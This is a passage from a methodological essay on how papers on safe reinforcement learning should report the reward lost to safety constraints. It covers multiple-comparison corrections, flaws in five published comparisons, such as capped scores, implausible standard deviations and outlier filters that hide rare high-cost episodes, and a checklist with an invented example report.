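Only the first result is significant under the Bonferroni correction, but three are under Holm's. Both corrections limit the chance of even one false positive to 5%. Neither requires the tests to be independent, which matters here because all the methods being compared share one baseline, so an unlucky set of baseline runs shifts every gap in the same direction.

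Confidence intervals also need a correction for multiple comparisons. For seven methods, each interval should have a level of 99.3%, so that all seven contain their true values at least 95% of the time. This makes each interval about 1.5 times as wide with ten pairs per method, and 2.7 times as wide with three. Some tests cannot reach significance under a strict correction. With ten pairs, the smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give is about 0.002, but Bonferroni would require 0.0003 for 168 comparisons.

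Several cost limits on one task have a natural order, so the experimenter can test them in sequence, each at the full significance level, with no correction for multiple tests. The plan must specify the order, for example testing non-inferiority at a limit of 35, then 25, then 15, and stopping at the first failure. A false claim is then possible only if the first limit with an unacceptable loss passes its test, so the overall error rate doesn't grow.

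Claims of little or no performance loss need correction for multiple comparisons as much as claims of a loss do. If eight mechanisms all have a true loss equal to the margin, each has a 2.5% chance of passing the test. The chance that at least one passes is up to 20%, and the paper would probably feature that one.

### What published comparisons report

Five recent sources show how far common practice is from these standards. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared seven safe algorithms with unconstrained TRPO on robot tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced O3SRL, which learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares algorithms from its software library for safe reinforcement learning. The other two are the SB-TRPO and CRAX studies discussed earlier.

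| Source | Runs per method | Variation reported | Unconstrained baseline in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 | None in the results tables | TRPO |
| Chemingui and colleagues | 3, and 6 in an extra check | Standard deviation | None |
| Wagner and colleagues | 5 | Standard deviation | None |
| OmniSafe | 5 | Distribution of episodes, without outliers | None |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 95% interval for each method | PPO |

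CRAX comes closest to what a reader needs because it reports ten runs, intervals and a baseline from the same code. But its intervals describe each method separately, so readers have to work out for themselves the uncertainty of the difference in performance between methods. Its summary table of wins has no intervals.

#### A score that cannot show a gain

GUARD builds every algorithm on TRPO with the same network and training procedure, which makes TRPO the right baseline. But its normalised reward is

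$$\min\left(\frac{\text{algorithm's reward}}{\text{TRPO's reward}},\ 1\right)$$

so a constrained agent that beats TRPO gets the same score as one that only matches it. On a task where a simple robot must reach goals among eight hazards, the Lagrangian method TRPO-FAC had an average return of 26.97, against 26.23 for TRPO. The normalised score hides this difference. With two runs per method the difference may be noise, and TRPO-FAC's safety cost of 2.16 was above the target of zero.

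The cap also makes noise look like a performance loss. Suppose a method has no effect, and its ratio to TRPO varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Capping lowers every ratio above 1 to 1 but leaves the ratios below 1 unchanged, so the average score falls to 0.96 and the method appears to reduce performance by 4%.

#### Standard deviations that are not between seeds

Wagner and colleagues describe their standard deviations as variability across five seeds. For safety cost, some of the published values are too large for that. The standard deviation s of n non-negative numbers with mean x̄ can never exceed

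$$s \le \sqrt{n}\;\bar x$$

because the most extreme case is one large value and n − 1 zeros. With five seeds, the standard deviation can be at most 2.24 times the mean. On the task where a hopping robot must keep to a speed limit, SB-TRPO's safety cost is 0.00028 ± 0.00208, a ratio of about 7. For C-TRPO, one of the methods compared with it, the ratio is 10, which requires around 100 values.

The published spread must therefore include other variation, perhaps between episodes or training epochs. Dividing it by √5 would not give a standard error, so readers cannot compute an interval from the table. Publishing the five averages for each method would solve this.

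Their main table also contains only constrained methods, so it can show which has the best safe reward, but not how much reward any of them gives up for safety.

#### Three seeds and six

Chemingui and colleagues repeat their main experiment with more seeds, which few papers do. They compare the average over the original three seeds with the average over six seeds that include those three, and conclude that the method is stable. On most tasks the average return barely changes, but on AntRun, where a four-legged robot must run along a corridor, it falls from 0.33 to 0.22. If the six-seed average includes the original three results, the three new seeds averaged only 0.11.

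The six-seed averages for safety cost cannot include the original three results. On DroneCircle, where a drone must fly in a circle, the average safety cost is 0.23 of the limit over three seeds and 0.02 over six. If the six included the original three, the new seeds would need to average −0.19, but safety cost cannot be negative. The same problem appears on CarCircle. The researchers may have retrained the original seeds, or some of the numbers may be wrong. In either case, six individual results per task would be more useful than two overlapping averages.

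Their main results have no unconstrained baseline, but an additional experiment on DroneCircle fills part of this gap. It fixes the penalty weight at several values, including zero. These are the normalised returns without a penalty and with O3SRL:

| Cost limit | Return without penalty | Return with O3SRL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.49 | −0.41 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.53 | −0.37 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 |

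The loss shrinks as the limit loosens, as expected. Without a penalty, the safety cost was about 91, far above all three limits. The table gives no measure of variation, so these gaps are rough estimates.

#### Removing the worst episodes

OmniSafe's two figures show the distribution of returns and safety costs over all training episodes from five seeds, excluding points more than three standard deviations from the mean. The accompanying text compares algorithms by their largest violations, which such a filter tends to remove.

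Suppose an agent has a safety cost of 15 in 98% of its episodes and 600 in the other 2%. Its average cost is 26.7, above a limit of 25. The standard deviation is about 82, so the high-cost episodes lie seven standard deviations above the mean. Removing them as outliers would lower the average to 15 and make the agent appear to meet the limit.

Making the disasters worse does not prevent the filter from removing them, because it also increases the standard deviation. If an agent's safety cost has only two possible values and the higher one occurs with probability p, that value lies

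$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 3 whenever p is below 10%, whether the higher value is 30 or 30,000. The filter therefore removes any disaster of this kind that happens in fewer than one episode in ten.

The figures appear in a copy of the documentation hosted separately from the project's main site. On the main site, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* describes its table of results as means and standard deviations from ten evaluations over multiple seeds. That description mentions no filter, so there is no reason to assume that the main results also leave out extreme values.

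### What conferences and readers need

In its 2025 paper checklist, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should say which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computing required.

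These requirements are sensible, but a paper can meet them without measuring how much safety constraints reduce performance. Correctly labeled error bars over test episodes satisfy the checklist even if only one agent was trained. The checklist also does not require a margin or an interval for the difference between two methods.

Krishnamachari recommends presenting a result in order of usefulness: the difference in natural units, the relative difference, the interval, the conditions under which it holds, and finally the test. A paper on safety should give both agents' safety costs right after the reward gap. It should also name the tasks or limits on which the mechanism did badly.

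A complete report of a reward gap covers these points:

- the estimand, including the task, the algorithms, the number of training steps and whether any filter was on during testing
- the cost limit and the safety cost each agent actually reached
- the margin, the confidence level and the primary outcome, with a dated record of when the experimenter chose them
- the number of settings tried for each agent, the runs per setting, and the seeds used for tuning
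- the number of final runs and the reason for it, including any runs added later
- whether the agents shared seeds, and whether the analysis used the pairs
- the method for computing intervals, and what the analyst resampled
- the correction for multiple comparisons, and how many comparisons there were
- every run that broke the limit, crashed or failed to learn, and how the analysis treated it
- a file with the return, safety cost and episode length of every run, along with the code and software versions

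Most of this fits in one paragraph and a link. Here is an invented example:

> We estimated the difference in undiscounted return per episode between PPO-Lagrangian (cost limit 25) and PPO after 500 million training steps. Before the final runs, we set a non-inferiority margin of 2.6 points, the largest loss our operators would accept. We tried the same 12 settings for each agent, with three runs per setting, and trained the chosen settings on 20 new seeds shared by both agents. From a ten-pair pilot, we had estimated that 20 pairs would give 80% power to show non-inferiority if the true loss was 1 point. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.9 and PPO 26.1, a difference of −1.2 points (−4.6%), with a paired 95% t-interval from −2.1 to −0.3. The constraint therefore reduces return on this task, but by less than the margin. The average safety cost was 21.3 (95% interval 18.9 to 23.7) with PPO-Lagrangian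 and 88 with PPO. Of the 20 PPO-Lagrangian runs, 17 met the limit (exact 95% interval for the share, 62% to 97%), and the worst had a safety cost of 34. One run learned poorly and scored 6 points less than its paired baseline. The averages include all runs. The accompanying data file contains the results of all 40 final runs and 72 tuning runs.

If the interval had run from −4.0 to 1.6, the conclusion would read: "We cannot tell from these data whether the safety constraint reduces reward on this task. The data are compatible with a loss of up to 4.0 points, which is more than our margin, and with a gain of up to 1.6." The rest of the paragraph would keep the same form, and the next experimenter could still use the result to choose a number of runs.
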